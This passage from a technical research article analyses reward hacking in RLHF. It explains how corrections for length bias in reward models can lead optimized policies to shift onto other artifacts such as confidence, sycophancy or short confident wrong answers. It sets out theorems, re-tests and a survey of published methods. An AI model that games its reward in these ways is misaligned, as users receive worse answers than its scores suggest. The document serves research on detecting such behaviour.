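|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
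| Stays the same | No visible effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Neutral and harmful substitution are two forms of the same outcome. In contaminated success, another artifact has changed but users are still better off overall, so it is easy to mistake for full success.

Overcorrection can happen because the correction is too strong or because the targeted feature was useful. To tell the two apart, a developer can repeat the correction at lower strengths. If a weaker version improves the true reward, the original was too strong, and if none does, the feature probably carried something users needed. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Bu and colleagues on prompts where annotators preferred the longer reply. Balancing the training data by length and giving the reward model a separate head for length each more than doubled its failure rate on these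 prompts.

The same correction can also fall into different classes depending on the data used to calculate it. For example, a length correction based on GPT-4's labels may remove more or less than one based on human labels.

One problem with the classification is that it counts any change in another artifact, even a decrease. If a length correction also made replies less sycophantic, it would be classified as contaminated success instead of full success. Because every average changes a little in real data, Lamparth and colleagues ignore changes within the margin of error. But they don't adjust for the number of artifacts tested, so a developer who tracks more of them is more likely to get a false alarm. They accept this because they prefer false alarms to missed substitutions.

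### What a fixed test set cannot show

The targeted artifact can pass its test by construction. A typical correction fits the reward as a weighted sum of features on the audit distribution, then subtracts the part due to the targeted feature:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - g_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the targeted feature, such as length, and $g_i$ is its weight in the fit. Repeating the fit on the same audit data necessarily gives length a weight of zero and leaves the other weights unchanged. This result doesn't show what an optimized policy will do, because the policy's replies follow a different distribution, the *policy-induced distribution*.

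Park and colleagues found that in DPO, the reward implied by the policy was only weakly correlated with length on the preference data, but substantially correlated on the policy's own replies. Even when training included a length penalty, length explained 19% to 37% of the variation in that reward on the policy's replies in 11 of 12 settings.

The first theorem by Lamparth and colleagues shows that a broader audit can't solve the problem in general. Their proof uses replies with three features, which we can call length, confidence and quality. The reward model adds all three, the true reward is quality alone, and the correction removes length. The features are uncorrelated in the audit data.

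The proof then considers four starting policies that differ only in how length correlates with the other two features in their replies. For each policy, removing length changes the average of another feature by $-\rho/\beta$, where $\rho$ is that feature's correlation with length. The table shows the results for $\beta = 1$. (The proof allows any small positive number in place of 0.1.)

| Outcome | Length–confidence correlation | Length–quality correlation | Change in confidence | Change in true reward |
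|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful mitigation | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Contaminated success | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Harmful substitution | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Overcorrection | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The audit data, the reward model and the correction are the same in all four cases, so every score calculated from them is the same too. Adding more features to the audit or knowing the true reward of every reply in it doesn't help, because the missing information is about the policy that developers will train.

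Confidence falls in the case that the proof calls harmful substitution, so the policy ends up with less of both artifacts, which most people wouldn't call substitution. Changing the length–confidence correlation from 0.5 to −0.5 makes confidence rise by 0.5 and doesn't affect the rest of the proof, so the theorem also holds for hacking that moves from one artifact to another.

The proof requires audit replies that differ from the starting policy's. If a developer samples the audit replies from the starting policy and knows $\beta$, weighting each reply by $e^{r/\beta}$ gives an estimate of what the optimized policy will do. Shapira and colleagues' formula for predicting sycophancy works the same way. The estimate becomes unreliable when the optimized policy often gives replies that the starting policy almost never gives.

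Tests that only check which reply scores higher also can't detect changes in the reward's scale. Doubling every reward leaves all the rankings unchanged but has the same effect on training as halving $\beta$. A correction that changes the scale can therefore change the policy without changing the reward model's accuracy on a benchmark.

According to the second theorem, a developer can distinguish the outcomes by measuring the true reward and the other artifacts in the replies of both optimized policies. This follows almost directly from the definitions, which classify outcomes by how those measurements differ between the policies. The theorem is still useful because it identifies what to measure. But developers can't observe the true reward directly, so they have to use a substitute, such as factual accuracy, which may miss other aspects of quality.

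The first theorem proves that audits can mislead, but it doesn't show how often they do. Wen and colleagues trained policies against ten reward models and compared the policies' results with the reward models' accuracy on RewardBench. The rank correlation was 0.75 for Best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. A fixed test therefore gives useful information about the policy, but not enough to certify that a correction worked.

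### Published corrections under optimization

Lamparth and colleagues re-tested two published length corrections on five reward models with Best-of-N. One was *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, which subtracts the typical score for a reply's length. The other was the method from Fein and colleagues that removes a direction from the reward model's representation. (Lamparth and Fein worked on both the re-test and the second method.)

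On open-ended prompts, the calibration again nearly eliminated the overall correlation between length and reward, but the average size of the correlation among replies to the same prompt rose slightly. All three Skywork models went from favouring longer replies to favouring shorter ones. On maths problems, this average also rose, from 0.076 to 0.096, but all five models ended up favouring longer replies.

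The effects on the selected replies were mostly small. Replies chosen with the calibrated reward had length-controlled win rates of 48.2% to 51.2% against those chosen with the uncorrected reward, and two of the five rates were significantly below 50%. The largest loss was on maths with the Allen Institute's reward model, where accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. The direction-removal method also fell short with that reward model, as Fein and colleagues had found.

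This is direct evidence that a correction can pass its own test and still make selection worse. But the re-test didn't measure other artifacts, so it can't distinguish substitution from overcorrection. A fixed test could also have revealed part of the problem if it had compared replies to the same prompt instead of pooling replies across prompts.

Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 published works on reducing such biases. In five of them, including the two re-tested methods, true reward fell in at least one setting. Another 12 reported that the optimized policy improved, but didn't report the effect on a stated list of other artifacts. The remaining 13 didn't measure how true reward changed for an optimized policy. None of the 30 measured the policy's confidence, although a length penalty is likely to affect it.

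The survey shows that these methods' published results can't rule out substitution, though some of the methods may have succeeded fully. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction on at least two starting policies from different model families, with Best-of-N or a short training run, and reporting length, confidence and sycophancy along with correctness. Their own GRPO experiment used only one starting policy.

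Passing such a test would show only that none of the tracked artifacts had increased. A policy might have started doing something the test doesn't track, such as inventing quotations. The test also compares averages, so it would miss a policy that became overconfident on hard questions and equally underconfident on easy ones.

### The same pattern in image classifiers

Researchers had already seen this problem in image classifiers, which can use shortcuts like the background of a photo or a watermark instead of the object. Li and colleagues reported in 2023 that reducing reliance on one shortcut can increase reliance on another, which they called the Whac-A-Mole dilemma. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) notes that there is still no theory of when this happens, and that edited training images cover only some of the shortcuts in real data.

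An image classifier has no policy searching for high scores, so any shift from one artifact to another must happen during training. If the background stops predicting the label but the watermark still does, training tends to make the classifier rely more on the watermark. Retraining a reward model so that it can't use length might cause a similar shift, because the other weights are refitted. Subtracting length from a finished reward model doesn't, because those weights stay the same.

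In LMSYS's analysis of Chatbot Arena votes, the weight on lists was more than three times as large when the regression left out length. This gives an idea of how much more weight a reward model might put on lists if it can't use length. Policy training could then increase the use of lists.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) also criticizes the usual tests of such corrections, because they check whether a model avoids known shortcuts but not whether it has learned features that matter for the task. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) describes the interaction between several shortcuts as an open problem for language models too, and a harder one when some shortcuts are unknown.

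### Do general methods escape the problem?

RRM and CARP don't target one named artifact, so the first theorem doesn't apply to them directly. In principle, they could avoid substitution by removing the reward for every artifact at once. But Lamparth and colleagues point out that a correction that removes several artifacts on the audit distribution may not remove them on the policy's own replies. They also note that RRM's guarantee depends on its assumed causal graph, on faithfulness, and on the rule that a reply written for another prompt always loses.

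RRM's added pairs don't remove a preference for agreement with the user, so if RRM weakens the reward for length and stock phrases, agreement could have more influence on which reply wins. This is a reasonable concern because replies that endorsed the poster in the Reddit data tended to be shorter. RRM's policy did write shorter replies than the ordinary policy, but Liu and colleagues didn't report whether it agreed with users more often.

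CARP may discourage padding and digressions, but its score can miss factual errors. If the reward for padding falls, a policy could still raise its reward by giving short, confident answers that are on topic but wrong. The win rates that Lu and colleagues reported don't show whether the replies CARP selected were more accurate.
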